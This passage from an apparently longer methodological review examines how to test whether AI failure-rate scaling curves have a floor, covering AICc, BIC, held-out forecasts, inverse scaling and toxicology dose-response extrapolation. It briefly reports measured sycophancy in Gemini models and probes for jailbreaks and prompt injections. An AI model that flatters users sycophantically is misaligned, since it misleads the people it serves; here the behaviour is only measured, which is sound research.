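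The floor curve had the lowest AICc for two of the three designs. For the third, a broken power law scored 1.4 points lower. Großmann and colleagues considered this difference marginal and used the floor curve for all three designs to keep them comparable.

One of the two wins depends on how one counts parameters. In a separate set of fits, against the amount of training data, the floor curve scored exactly 7.00 worse than the power law for every design. This happens if the best floor is zero, because both curves then fit identically and only their penalties differ. With seven data points, the penalties differ by 7 if K is 2 for the power law and 3 for the floor curve, which leaves out the noise variance. Counting the variance would make the difference 14. The table shows how counting it changes the comparison in the parameter series for the largest design, which also takes the angles between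 atomic bonds into account.

| Curve | AICc as published | Akaike weight | AICc with variance counted | Akaike weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | −44.4 | 3% | −37.4 | 50% |
| Power law with floor | −51.2 | 77% | −37.2 | 44% |
| Broken power law | −47.2 | 11% | −33.2 | 6% |
| Broken power law, free amplitude | −47.0 | 10% | −5.0 | 0% |

Akaike weights convert the scores into shares of support that add up to 100%. In this series the floor curve's RSS was about 7.15 times smaller than the power law's, just below the threshold of 7.39 for seven points, so its apparent clear win becomes a tie. The other win is secure because the floor curve's RSS was about 43 times smaller there.

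Even the secure win shows only that the floor curve beat the other three over this range, with 20,000 training materials. Großmann and colleagues then varied the amount of training data from 2,500 to 160,000 materials and fitted the loss to both data and model size. They tried one equation that combines the two effects in a single expression and another that adds them, as Hoffmann and colleagues do. The combined equation won by a wide margin, with an AICc of −344.5 against −253.7 for one design and −359.6 against −285.2 for the other. It fitted well without a separate floor, and when they added a floor to the additive equation, its fitted value was zero.

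Both equations still level off as the network grows, but the level depends on the amount of data. The floor in the winning curves for the parameter series therefore applied only to 20,000 materials. Großmann and colleagues had reason to expect this, because their data came from physical calculations rather than noisy measurements. With enough data and a large enough network, nothing should keep the loss above zero. The amount of data may not be the full explanation, though, because improvement slowed at about 10 million parameters however much data was used. If data were the only limit, larger training sets should postpone the slowdown.

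### Thousands of prompts, six models

A researcher who tests six models on 1,000 prompts each could treat the 6,000 results as separate observations. With n = 6,000, the small-sample correction nearly disappears, and the floor curve needs to fit only slightly better to get the lower AICc. Whether this is legitimate depends on where the noise comes from.

If the models lie exactly on a smooth curve, the only noise is sampling error, which the researcher can calculate. Maier argues that AICc is then the wrong criterion, because its correction is needed only when the variance is unknown, and lists astrophysics papers that used it anyway. The right formula for any number of models is RSS/σ² + 2k, where σ is each model's own sampling error and the first term measures the misfit. For the five invented models of the previous section, the misfit was 0.08 without a floor and 0.00 with one, so AIC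 is 4.08 for the power law and 6.00 for the floor curve. The floor curve has the lower AIC only if its extra parameter reduces the misfit by more than 2.

Models seldom lie exactly on a curve, however. Suppose they again scatter around it by about one percentage point, but the researcher accounts only for sampling error. If the true floor is zero and the failure rates are around 18%, AICc selects a false floor about 14% of the time with 1,000 prompts per model and about 43% of the time with 100,000. The maximum is about half, because the scatter is as likely to bend the curve away from a floor as toward one. More prompts raise the error rate because they shrink the stated error but not the real scatter, so AICc increasingly treats random differences in training as evidence of a floor.

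When differences between models dominate the noise, n is therefore the number of models. Ton and Daffertshofer (2015), in *Model selection for identifying power-law scaling*, faced the same choice of n with long signals, such as recordings of brain activity. They measured how strongly a signal fluctuates over intervals of different lengths and tested whether the result followed a power law. Most of their simulated signals had 131,072 readings, but they set n to 99, the number of interval lengths. They also noted that with fewer lengths the criterion tends to select curves that are too simple, as it does with few models.

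Repeated training runs are harder to count. If a researcher trains three models at each of six sizes, n could be 18 or 6. It is 18 if the scatter comes from things that differ between runs, such as the random starting values. But the three runs at each size also share settings such as the learning rate. If that rate suits one size badly, all three runs will miss the curve in the same direction, and averaging them will not help. Großmann and colleagues averaged three runs per size and used n = 7. In Feng and Frank's study, each larger training set contained the smaller ones, so an unusual sample could affect all eight sizes. Feng and Frank therefore resampled whole series instead of single points when they estimated the uncertainty of their learning curves.

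A researcher can also add the variance between repeated runs to the sampling variance and use the formula for known noise. This avoids both the extreme penalty of AICc and the false confidence of counting prompts. The noise estimate will be too low if the runs at each size share a problem, but it is still better than assuming no scatter.

### Akaike weights, averages and BIC

Only differences between AICc scores are meaningful. As a rough guide, Burnham and Anderson regard a curve within 2 points of the best as well supported, one 4 to 7 points behind as having considerably less support, and one more than 10 points behind as having essentially none. They also give each curve an Akaike weight, which is exp(−Δ/2) divided by the sum of that quantity over all the curves, where Δ is the difference between the curve's score and the best score. They interpret the weight as the probability that the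 curve loses the least information of those compared. Maier notes that not everyone accepts this interpretation, and proposes a significance test instead for data with known errors.

Even on Burnham and Anderson's reading, a weight is not the probability that a floor exists. Suppose the power law and the floor curve fit the data equally well. The floor curve's weight is then 5% with ten AI models, 0.9% with eight, and about one in three million with six. These differences come entirely from AICc's penalty for the floor curve's extra parameter. A reader who took the six-model weight as the probability of a floor would be almost certain that none exists, even though the data are compatible with a floor at a 5% failure rate.

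Researchers can also use the weights to average the curves instead of picking one. Averaging the floor makes little sense. If one curve has a floor of 5% and an equally weighted one has none, the average is 2.5%, a floor that neither curve has. Averaging predictions is more useful. For the two example curves of the previous section, equal weights give an average failure rate of 8.2% at 1 trillion parameters and about 4.6% at 100 trillion. Burnham and Anderson's formula for the uncertainty includes the disagreement between curves, which contributes 0.7 points to the standard error at 1 trillion and about 1.6 at 100 trillion. But with six models, AICc gives nearly all the weight to the power law instead of weighting the curves equally, so the average hides their disagreement.

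Many researchers use the Bayesian information criterion, BIC, instead. Its formula is n·ln(RSS/n) + K·ln(n), so each extra parameter adds ln(n) to the score. BIC favors simple curves in large samples, as its reputation suggests, but with seven or fewer points ln(n) is less than 2, so BIC penalizes extra parameters even less than plain AIC does. With six models, BIC favors adding a floor if doing so reduces the RSS by a factor of more than 1.35, while AICc requires a factor of more than 148.

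Suppose that adding a floor to a fit of six models makes the RSS ten times smaller. The floor curve then has a BIC weight of 99.8%, but the power law has an AICc weight of 99.97%. Neither weight reflects the actual strength of the data, which are moderately good evidence for a floor, since noise alone would produce a positive floor with such an improvement about 0.7% of the time. With so few models, the choice to report only one of the two criteria largely determines the answer.

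The criteria are also designed for different purposes. As the sample grows, BIC selects what Burnham and Anderson call the quasi-true curve, the simplest of those that come closest to reality. AIC is designed to select the curve that will predict best given the amount of data available, which can be simpler than the quasi-true one. The quasi-true curve seems closer to what someone asking about a floor wants to know, but BIC is guaranteed to find it only in very large samples. Even then, a probability near 1 would show that the selected curve is the best of the set, but not that it is true.

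### Nonlinear curves and proportions

The derivation of AICc assumes a curve that is linear in its parameters and normally distributed noise with constant variance. *Inadmissibility of the corrected Akaike information criterion* (2022) explains that the correction is exact on average under these conditions. A floor curve fitted to failure rates meets neither condition.

The curve is nonlinear because of the exponent b, and its floor cannot go below zero. If the true floor is zero, noise will push the best estimate to zero about half the time. The floor then doesn't improve the fit, but AICc still adds the penalty for a full parameter. This happened in the fits of Großmann and colleagues where the difference in AICc was exactly 7. The penalty is too high in such cases, but nobody has a simple formula for the right one.

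Fitting a curve of the wrong shape can also shift AICc by an unknown amount, as Maier shows, because when the noise is unknown, RSS mixes it with the curve's systematic errors. Plain AIC does not have this problem when the noise is known. Both candidates may be wrong here, as with Ignatov's simulated curves, which bend steadily without a floor.

The noise in a failure rate also depends on the rate. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error is about 1.4 points at a rate of 30% and 0.3 points at 1%. Ordinary least squares treats these errors as equal, so the small models, which fail most, dominate the comparison, and the large ones, which provide the most information about the floor, have little influence. Taking logarithms reverses the problem, because the relative error is about 5% at a rate of 30% and 31% at 1%, so the largest models now have the noisiest points. The two approaches can select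 different curves, and a researcher cannot compare their AICc scores, which are in different units. Weighting each model according to its own sampling error avoids these problems, except where there are so few failures that the normal distribution is a poor approximation.

*Bootstrap-based model selection criteria for beta regressions* (2014) points out that AIC applies to any class of curve, while the correction in AICc has to be derived separately for each. For beta regression, which is designed for proportions, the paper's alternative is to estimate the penalty by simulation. Simulation can also check directly for a floor. The researcher fits the power law without a floor, generates many artificial data sets from it with realistic sampling error and scatter, fits the curve with and without a floor to each, and counts how often a floor improves the fit as much as it did in the real data.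 This takes account of the boundary, the exponent and the uneven noise, and it works for five models. Like AICc, though, it compares the curves only over the sizes that the researcher tested.

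## Whether predicting the next model confirms a floor

A held-out test checks a curve beyond the sizes used to fit it. The researcher fits the curve to the smaller models, records its prediction for a larger one, and only then measures the larger model. The order matters because someone who has seen the result can adjust the curve, or leave a model out of the fit, until the prediction matches.

The held-out model should also be larger than all the others. Ignatov's comparison of rival curves left out models from the middle of each series, which is a much easier test. For example, *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) used curves to predict the error of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, at one size left out of the fit. Some predictions were below 0% or above 100%, but only when the missing size was the smallest or the largest.

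### How far ahead two curves separate

The two example curves for five models of 1 to 100 billion parameters, one without a floor and one with a floor of 5%, each predict a failure rate for a sixth, larger model. Testing that model on 1,000 prompts can distinguish the curves only if their predictions differ by more than about two standard errors.

| Sixth model (parameters) | Times larger than the fifth | Gap between predictions (points) | Two standard errors (points) |
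|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 3 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 trillion | 30 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 trillion | 100 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

To distinguish the curve with a floor from the one without, the sixth model has to be a little over 20 times larger than the fifth. If it is only three times larger and fails on 10% of prompts, both curves will have predicted its failure rate to within half a percentage point. A researcher who had fitted only the curve with a floor could truthfully report a successful prediction, even though the other curve would have passed the same test.

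This calculation treats both curves as known exactly, but each forecast has its own error, which Zhao and Ren show grows with the logarithm of the distance beyond the fitted models. When the curve without a floor is fitted to 1,000 prompts per model, its forecast has a standard error of about 0.7 points at these sizes, nearly as large as the sampling error of the new measurement. Allowing for the forecast error raises the required step from about 20 times to about 50 times.

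A high floor is easier to test. The best-fitting curve with a floor of 10% predicts a failure rate of 12.0% at 300 billion parameters, 2.4 percentage points more than the curve without a floor, and 1,000 prompts would be barely enough to tell the two apart. A test on the next model can therefore provide evidence against a floor just below the last measured rate, but it provides little evidence about a lower one.

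### Predicting safety probes one size ahead

Wu and Wei ran held-out tests on their safety probes. They built six datasets, covering false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each dataset contains pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. They trained two kinds of probe on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labeled examples. They measured probe error as 1 minus AUROC, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

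Three of the families had enough sizes for a held-out test. For each combination of family, task and probe, Wu and Wei fitted a power law without a floor to at least the three smallest models and recorded the predicted error for the next size before measuring it. Of the 72 predictions made with the largest number of labels, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. A straight line through the two largest fitted models, with error plotted against the logarithm of size, came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

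Probe error changes little from one model size to the next, so even a poor method can predict it fairly closely. Wu and Wei therefore included a baseline called persistence, which predicts that a larger model will have the same error as the largest model in the fit. This amounts to assuming that the error has already reached its floor. They then fitted only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, up to 3 billion parameters, and predicted the errors of the four larger ones for 11 combinations of probe and task.

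| Model predicted | Times larger than the 3B model | Power law within 0.02 | Persistence within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.5 | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 4.8 | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 24 | 73% | 18% |

The power law and the assumption that errors had stopped falling worked equally well for predicting the next model size. They differed only at sizes beyond that, where the assumption usually failed and the power law did not. This is good evidence that the errors had not reached a floor at 3 billion parameters.

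It is harder to tell whether they have a lower floor. Wu and Wei also fitted two equations that include a constant for the error that would remain with unlimited model size and labels. The constant was zero on five of the six Qwen2.5 tasks and at most 0.002 on policy violations. Most of the 90% intervals contained only zero, and the widest reached 0.033.

These intervals assume that the equations are right, but neither equation did well in another of Wu and Wei's tests. The task was to predict whether more labels or a larger model would be the cheaper way to reach a target error. The two equations with a constant were correct in 17 and 20 of 45 cases, while the curves that Wu and Wei recommend were correct in 33.

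The model sizes also span too small a range to rule out a floor. On false statements, the error fell from 0.18 to 0.056 across the seven Qwen2.5 models. A curve with a floor of 0.03 can pass through both endpoints and stay within 0.01 of a pure power law at every size between them. One of the seven models lay 0.012 from Wu and Wei's line, so a difference of 0.01 would be hard to detect. Beyond the endpoints, the two curves would not differ by 0.02 until roughly 40 trillion parameters. Predictions that only have to come within 0.02 therefore cannot rule out a floor of 0.03, which is more than half of the largest model's error.

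### A floor in labels that falls as models grow

Increasing the labels instead of the model size does produce a floor. Wu and Wei describe the error with

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B/(B + D√N)

where D is the number of labels, B is a constant and E(N) is the floor for a model with N billion parameters. With no labels the error is 0.5, and as D grows the last term vanishes.

On false statements, the probe on the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor. According to the equation, a million labels would bring it within 0.002 of that floor, so adding more would barely help. But the floor depends on the model's size. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the probe got halfway with about 240 labels, and its floor was less than a third as high.

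Training can lower the floor even when model size is fixed. With a million labels, the simpler kind of probe had an error of 0.286 on OLMo-3 7B early in the model's training and 0.111 on the released version.

The floor of one model's learning curve is also a poor guide for choosing between more labels and a larger model. One rule in Wu and Wei's comparison fitted a curve with a floor to the current model's results, then recommended more labels if the curve reached the target and a larger model if it didn't. It chose the cheaper option in only 18 of the 45 cases.

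### When a limit improves the fit but spoils the forecast

Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, studied programs that search for valid equations, such as x + 0 = x, and add them to a set of rules. Because the set grows, the counterpart of a floor is a ceiling. Rovai ran five searches for 500 rounds each and used AIC to compare a power law, a curve that levels off at a ceiling, and a third curve.

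The preferred curve kept changing when the series were short. The saturating curve was preferred in four of the five searches after 30 rounds, in one after 50 and in three after 100. After 200, 300 and 500 rounds, it was preferred in all five. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because the searches shared the same settings and each round's total included all the earlier rules.

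The result reversed in a held-out test, in which Rovai fitted the curves to the first 100 rounds and predicted the other 400. The power law was more accurate in all five searches, and the saturating curve placed the slowdown too early. The final sets contained about 900 to 1,200 rules, and the typical error was 11 to 130 rules for the power law and 78 to 504 for the saturating curve.

These results are compatible, because leaving out a real limit can improve a forecast when the series is too short to estimate that limit. But the power law's better forecasts are not evidence that growth will continue forever, since the searches had barely reached the size at which the fitted curves begin to level off.

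Rovai also tried the test on two libraries of computer-checked mathematics. For mathlib4, the saturating curve fitted to 30 months of new files predicted the next 30 months with about a seventh of the power law's error. For the older mathcomp library, measured by contributions, the power law's error was about 67 times smaller than the saturating curve's. Rovai suggests that only mathlib4 had reached the stage where growth slows.

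### How often the trend itself changes

A forecast can also fail because the larger models no longer follow the earlier trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 language tasks from an earlier study, plotting performance on each task against the models' loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

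On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance changed direction in one set of experiments but improved smoothly in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The 39% therefore applies to one collection of models and tests, and Lourie and colleagues note that better methods may raise it.

A forecast can be useful even when the trend is irregular. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that logistic (S-shaped) curves predicted accuracy across 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56%. A neural network trained on the results of earlier models reduced that to 1.99%. Errors of this size may be acceptable when forecasting the next model, but they are large compared with a supposed floor of 5%.

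Sudden improvement is the case most likely to mislead someone looking for a floor. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Delphi, a family of language models built for scaling studies, on grade-school mathematics problems. Models trained with fewer than 10^22 arithmetic operations failed on 98% to 99.5% of the problems across a more than 300-fold range of computation, which looks like a floor. The largest model, trained with 10^23 operations, solved 25.9%, so its failure rate was 74.1%.

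Standard curves can also overestimate how well a larger model will do. A curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which solved almost none of a set of competition problems, predicted nearly 100% success for the 32-billion-parameter model. It solved 12%. Van Adrichem and colleagues got better forecasts by showing the models parts of worked solutions, so that even the small ones sometimes succeeded, and fitting one curve to both model size and the amount of help. This cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

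In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted a floor curve to the negative logarithm of the Pythia models' success rate on the same grade-school problems. With one attempt per problem, the fitted floor was about 2, which would cap success at e^(-2), or about 14%, at any amount of computation. The largest Delphi model nearly doubled that success rate with about five times the computation of the largest Pythia model. Delphi had different training data, so the cap could at best have been conditional on the training data.

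Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted the curve to successively larger sets of Pythia models and predicted the largest model's result each time. The predictions and the fitted constants became reliable only when the fit included models that used at least about a hundredth of the largest model's computation.

Trends can also change gradually. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured the computation needed to train undesirable stated dispositions out of Qwen2.5 models. Across all sizes, this computation grew roughly as N^0.48, where N is model size, but among the larger models the exponent rose towards 1. Canale proves that when the total is a sum of power laws with different exponents, fits to small models underestimate later growth, because the fastest-growing term eventually makes up most of the total.

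### Inverse scaling that reversed

In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered rewards for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Its organizers selected 11 such tasks, using models with up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022) then tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on the same tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model the organizers had used. Performance still worsened with size on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one.

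Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are capable enough to attempt an easier but wrong task, which larger models can ignore, though they did not test this explanation. They also caution that on several of the six tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports the opposite pattern on a prompt-injection task, where models improved with size at first and then got worse. Early progress on a safety test therefore did not guarantee later progress.

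*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) covers nine of the Prize tasks. Longer reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini mostly helped or made no difference on those tasks. On newly designed tasks, longer reasoning made performance worse. These experiments varied the amount of reasoning, not model size, so they do not directly test the original trends.

Inverse scaling with size still occurs. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 subtasks on which larger vision-language models did worse than smaller ones in at least three of four families. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), larger models did worse on 7.7% of benchmark problems, but experiments with the prompts traced this to overthinking rather than a lack of ability.

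The effect of model size can also reverse from one generation to the next. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, scoring 1.94 against 1.71. In the next generation, the larger models were slightly less sycophantic, at 1.46 against 1.53.

### When forecasts succeed

Scaling curves can nevertheless predict very well. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team that built the Delphi models registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, and it came within 0.2%. The forecast used 300 times less computation than the training run. For the particle-physics models of Uslu and colleagues, the five held-out predictions had an average error of 0.26%.

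Both teams predicted loss within a single family of models and data. Loss changes smoothly even when a model gets almost every answer wrong, whereas success on a test can stay near zero and then rise. Loss for the largest Delphi model was predictable to within 0.2%, but when van Adrichem and colleagues fitted standard curves to the mathematics scores, their forecasts for that model were 12 to 13 percentage points too low.

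Held-out tests can also distinguish between equations if they include enough high-compute runs. In *Skaling* (2026), an equation that combines the effects of model size and data predicted 112 such runs with an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the error from Hoffmann and colleagues' additive equation. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) reports that including a constant improved predictions of image-classification error. This supports keeping the constant when forecasting over a similar range, but it does not show that the fitted value is the true limit.

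### Designing a small-scale test

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how to forecast from language models with as few as 4 million parameters. The most important step was tuning the hyperparameters, the training settings such as the learning rate. They found no clear trend when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per scale, and needed 256 to get an accurate curve. Small models were the most sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning can raise their errors more than those of larger models. This makes the curve look steeper at first and flatter later, as it would if there were a floor.

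Lourie and colleagues recommend using a few widely separated model sizes and holding out the largest. In their case study, they could fit two sizes and test a third because they also varied the amount of training data. A safety study with one failure rate per size needs at least four models, three to determine the floor curve and one to test it. The range of sizes also matters. In Wu and Wei's study, the exponent for false statements varied from 0.10 to 0.28 across sets of three neighboring Qwen2.5 sizes, and stabilized only with about four sizes covering a tenfold range.

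Lourie and colleagues calculate that errors at the ends of the size range affect the forecast more than errors in the middle, so the middle sizes need less tuning, though the team has not yet tried the full procedure. Repeated training runs also help. When van Adrichem and colleagues used a stronger model to guide the Delphi models' answers, averaging several runs at most scales gave a mean forecasting error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for the original single runs.

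Even careful experiments may not determine the limit. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate samples of 128 training runs at four sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the limit, called the irreducible loss, varied widely. This affected a comparison of two ways to arrange a language model's layers. Curves fitted with a separate limit for each design predicted that the one that did worse at every tested size would eventually overtake the other, but curves fitted with a shared limit predicted that it never would.

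To test a floor, a researcher should record predictions from both the best curve with a floor and the best curve without one, and choose a held-out model large enough that their predictions differ by more than the combined error. If no affordable model is that large, the experiment can still produce a useful forecast for the next model, but it cannot test the floor.

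## What dose-response research learned about extrapolation

Toxicologists extrapolated from a handful of data points decades before AI researchers did. They give groups of animals different doses of a substance and count how many in each group develop a problem such as a tumor. Pharmacologists run similar experiments with drugs and measure a benefit, such as pain relief. A dose-response curve relates the size of the effect to the dose. The curve is usually S-shaped when dose is on a logarithmic axis, with little effect at low doses, a steep rise in the middle and a plateau at high doses. The control group receives no dose, and researchers call its response the background.

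The most important questions are often about the two ends of the curve, where the data are poorest. Regulators ask about doses far below any an experiment could test, and drug developers ask about the largest effect a drug can have. The floor of a scaling curve can correspond to either end, depending on what we call the dose. If the dose is model size N, the floor is the plateau at high doses. If the dose is x = 1/N, the curve y = c + a·N^(-b) becomes y = c + a·x^b, and the floor c is the background response at zero dose, which corresponds to an infinitely large model. Toxicologists can measure the background with a control group, but AI researchers have to infer it because they can't test an infinitely large model.

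### Curves that agree until the dose is low

For a substance that causes cancer, regulators may want to find a dose that adds no more than one case per million people. Ordinary animal studies can detect only increases no smaller than 4 to 6 percentage points, according to a review for the UK Food Standards Agency, *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012), so any estimate of a much smaller risk has to come from a fitted curve.

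Toxicologists can choose from several dose-response curves. The single-hit curve, 1 − e^(−λd), where d is the dose and λ a constant, assumes that one damaging event in one cell can start a tumor. The log-normal curve assumes that each animal tolerates doses up to its own limit, and that the logarithms of these limits are normally distributed. The log-logistic curve is similar but allows for more animals with very low limits. The National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation*, part of a series on contaminants in drinking water, compares the three on a scale where a dose of 1 is the dose at which half the animals respond.

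| Dose | Log-normal | Log-logistic | Single-hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 84% | 94% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1/16 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 1/100 | 0.045% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.00003% | 0.026% | 0.07% |

(The last two log-normal values come from recalculating the curve that matches the rest of the column, because the printed ones do not fit it.)

An experiment of ordinary size could not distinguish these curves at doses from 1/16 to 4. But the dose that produces one tumor per million animals is about 1/730 on the log-normal curve and 1/690,000 on the single-hit curve, so the choice between them changes the "safe" dose by a factor of about 950.

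Even when the form of the curve is settled, data from a few small groups can leave the risk below the tested doses almost unknown. The National Academies' chapter fits a log-logistic curve to the number of rats that developed brain lesions after eating hexachlorophene, a disinfectant. Of the four dosed groups of 20 rats, the two given the lowest doses had no lesions, while 3 and 10 rats had them in the other two. The best fit gave a risk of about 3 in 100,000 at a total dose 2.5 times lower than the lowest tested. The 95% interval ran from 3 in 100 million to 9.5%.

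Mantel and Bryan (1961) had proposed a rule for such cases. They defined "virtual safety" as a risk of one in 100 million, started from a high confidence limit, and extrapolated downward along a log-normal curve with a shallower slope than experiments usually show. For one carcinogen, this gave a safe dose of 0.00000009 milligrams per mouse. They acknowledged that the target risk, confidence level and slope were arbitrary. The rule is cautious and makes its assumptions explicit, but it provides no evidence that the true curve is log-normal below the tested doses.

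### What 24,192 mice could not settle

Instead of looking for a better extrapolation rule, researchers can run a bigger experiment. In the 1970s the US National Center for Toxicological Research fed a known carcinogen, 2-acetylaminofluorene, to 24,192 female mice. According to Idahosa-Taylor, the researchers divided the mice into 81 treatment groups, with seven doses from 30 to 150 parts per million of the diet and a control group. They called it the ED01 study because they wanted to find the effective dose for a 1% increase in tumors. They did not design it to look for a threshold, a dose below which the substance causes no tumors.

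The researchers reported a nearly linear response over the tested doses and dismissed the idea of a threshold. A Society of Toxicology task force reanalyzed the data and disagreed. The response for bladder tumors was clearly not linear once the task force accounted for how early each tumor appeared, although the same data looked linear without the timing. The task force concluded that doses below 60 parts per million had no effect on bladder tumors. In *Response to the society of toxicology task force re-examination*, Kodell, Gaylor and colleagues (1983) defended the original analysis and argued that the task force had misunderstood parts of it.

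Two other toxicologists, Purchase and Auton, found that the appearance of a threshold depended on the axes. The threshold looked strong when they plotted tumor incidence on a linear axis against the logarithm of the dose, and much weaker when both axes were logarithmic. A linear vertical axis squeezes small values together near zero, so a threshold can seem to appear even if risk is exactly proportional to dose. The axis squeezes the small values of a power law without a floor in the same way.

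They also calculated that the researchers would have needed 27,000 mice at the lowest dose, more than in the entire study, to detect the observed increase in bladder tumors. So the data did not show whether the lowest dose was harmful. Another toxicologist, Waddell, later reported exact thresholds for both bladder and liver tumors, using a logarithmic dose scale that ran down to a single molecule. Critics objected that the analysis left out the control group because a logarithmic scale has no zero. That is a serious flaw, because without the background tumor rate nobody can tell whether a low dose caused additional tumors.

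The ED01 study measured risks several times smaller than usual, but researchers then argued about still smaller ones. Adding prompts to a scaling study has the same limitation, because it lets researchers measure lower failure rates but doesn't settle disputes about even lower rates.

### The argument from background cancer

Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes*, approached the question through the mechanism of cancer instead of the fit. Animals and people develop cancer even without the substance under test, so the processes that cause it are already under way. Suppose that the substance adds to one of these processes. If the existing causes amount to a dose D₀, and a dose d of the new substance contributes βd, the cancer rate is H(D₀ + βd) for some increasing curve H. For small d, this is approximately

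H(D₀) + β·H′(D₀)·d

where H′(D₀) is the slope of the curve at the background. The extra risk is proportional to d as long as that slope is positive. Nothing else about the shape of H matters, because a smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

For example, let H be the square of the total dose. Without a background, a dose of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the rate. With a background of 1, the same dose adds 1.01² − 1, or 0.0201, which is 201 times as much. The National Academies' chapter compares two versions of a log-normal curve with a background of 5%, one in which the substance acts independently of the background and one in which it adds to it. The two versions give almost the same extra risk at doses from 1 down to 0.01. At 0.00001, the extra risk is 0.2 per million if the substance acts independently and 19 per million if it adds to the background.

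The argument can also hold when every individual has a threshold, because the group need not have one. Cells, and people, would not all have the same threshold, and the background has already brought some of them close to theirs, so a small extra dose pushes a few over. Hattis (1999) makes the related point that the more widely thresholds vary within a population, the more gradually the share of people affected declines as the dose falls.

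Crump and colleagues also calculated how much a straight line drawn from the control group to a tested dose can overstate the extra risk at much lower doses. They assumed that a cell becomes cancerous after a series of changes, each of which the substance may speed up. If the tested dose doubles the background rate, the line overstates the extra risk by at most 44%, however many changes are involved. If the tested dose multiplies the background rate by 101, the line can be too high by a factor of about 22. The calculation therefore depends on measuring the background rate.

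The main objection is that a substance may not add to the background. Crump and colleagues accepted that if a substance acts by an entirely separate mechanism, the response is linear only when the curve has a positive slope at a dose of zero. They also limited the argument to substances that cause lasting changes in single cells. Idahosa-Taylor notes that the additivity assumption may be wrong and that the alternative is hard to check. Linearity did not displace the log-normal curve, either. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009) report in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* that a US National Research Council committee recommended estimating some low-dose risks from log-normal distributions of human sensitivity.

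Peto and colleagues gave nearly 5,000 rats one of two carcinogens in their drinking water at up to 16 dose levels. About 8% of untreated rats developed liver tumors, and below 1 part per million the extra liver tumors were roughly proportional to the dose. No untreated rats developed tumors of the esophagus, and the response there was not proportional to the dose. One would expect this pattern if the background rate matters. But the evidence at the lowest doses is thin. Peto and colleagues had to pool both sexes and both substances, and the trend across the four lowest dose levels, including zero, was barely statistically significant.

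The other experiment used 40,800 rainbow trout, which are much cheaper to keep than rodents and rarely develop liver cancer spontaneously. The experiment measured the response down to one cancer in 5,000 animals, according to *Indoles Derived From Glucobrassicin*, a review of cancer prevention research. Bailey and colleagues fitted nine curves to the results, and three fitted well. The table shows the dose at which each of those three curves predicts a risk of one in a million, and the dose given by a regulatory default that draws a straight line down from a 10% risk.

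| Curve | Liver cancer (parts per billion) | Stomach cancer (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 10% risk | 0.126 | 0.326 |
| Ryzin-Rai | 66 | 460 |
| Logit | 158 | 120 |
| Probit | 186 | 1,813 |

In both organs, the risk fell faster than the dose, so the straight line overestimated the risk over the range that Bailey and colleagues could measure. This does not contradict Crump and colleagues, because their bound guarantees near-linearity only where the extra risk is smaller than the background risk. For trout liver, the background risk is about 0.1%, near the limit of what even 40,800 fish can reveal. The shape of the curve may also depend on the substance. *Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food* describes other trout experiments in which the response to low doses of aflatoxin B1, a mold toxin, was linear.

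The argument from background did not settle the dispute, but it gave researchers more specific questions to study, namely whether a substance shares a mechanism with spontaneous cancers and how common those cancers are. Anyone who claims that a failure rate has a floor similarly needs to explain why some failures do not depend on model size.

### Maximum effects beyond the highest dose

At the other end of the curve, pharmacologists often use the maximum-effect curve, or Emax curve:

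E = E₀ + Emax·d/(ED50 + d)

E₀ is the response without the drug, Emax is the largest effect the drug can add, and ED50 is the dose that produces half that effect. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Evaluating Bias Reduction Methods in Binary Emax Model for Reliable Dose-Response Estimation* (2025) applies the same formula to the logarithm of the odds and raises the doses to a power λ, which controls how steeply the response rises.

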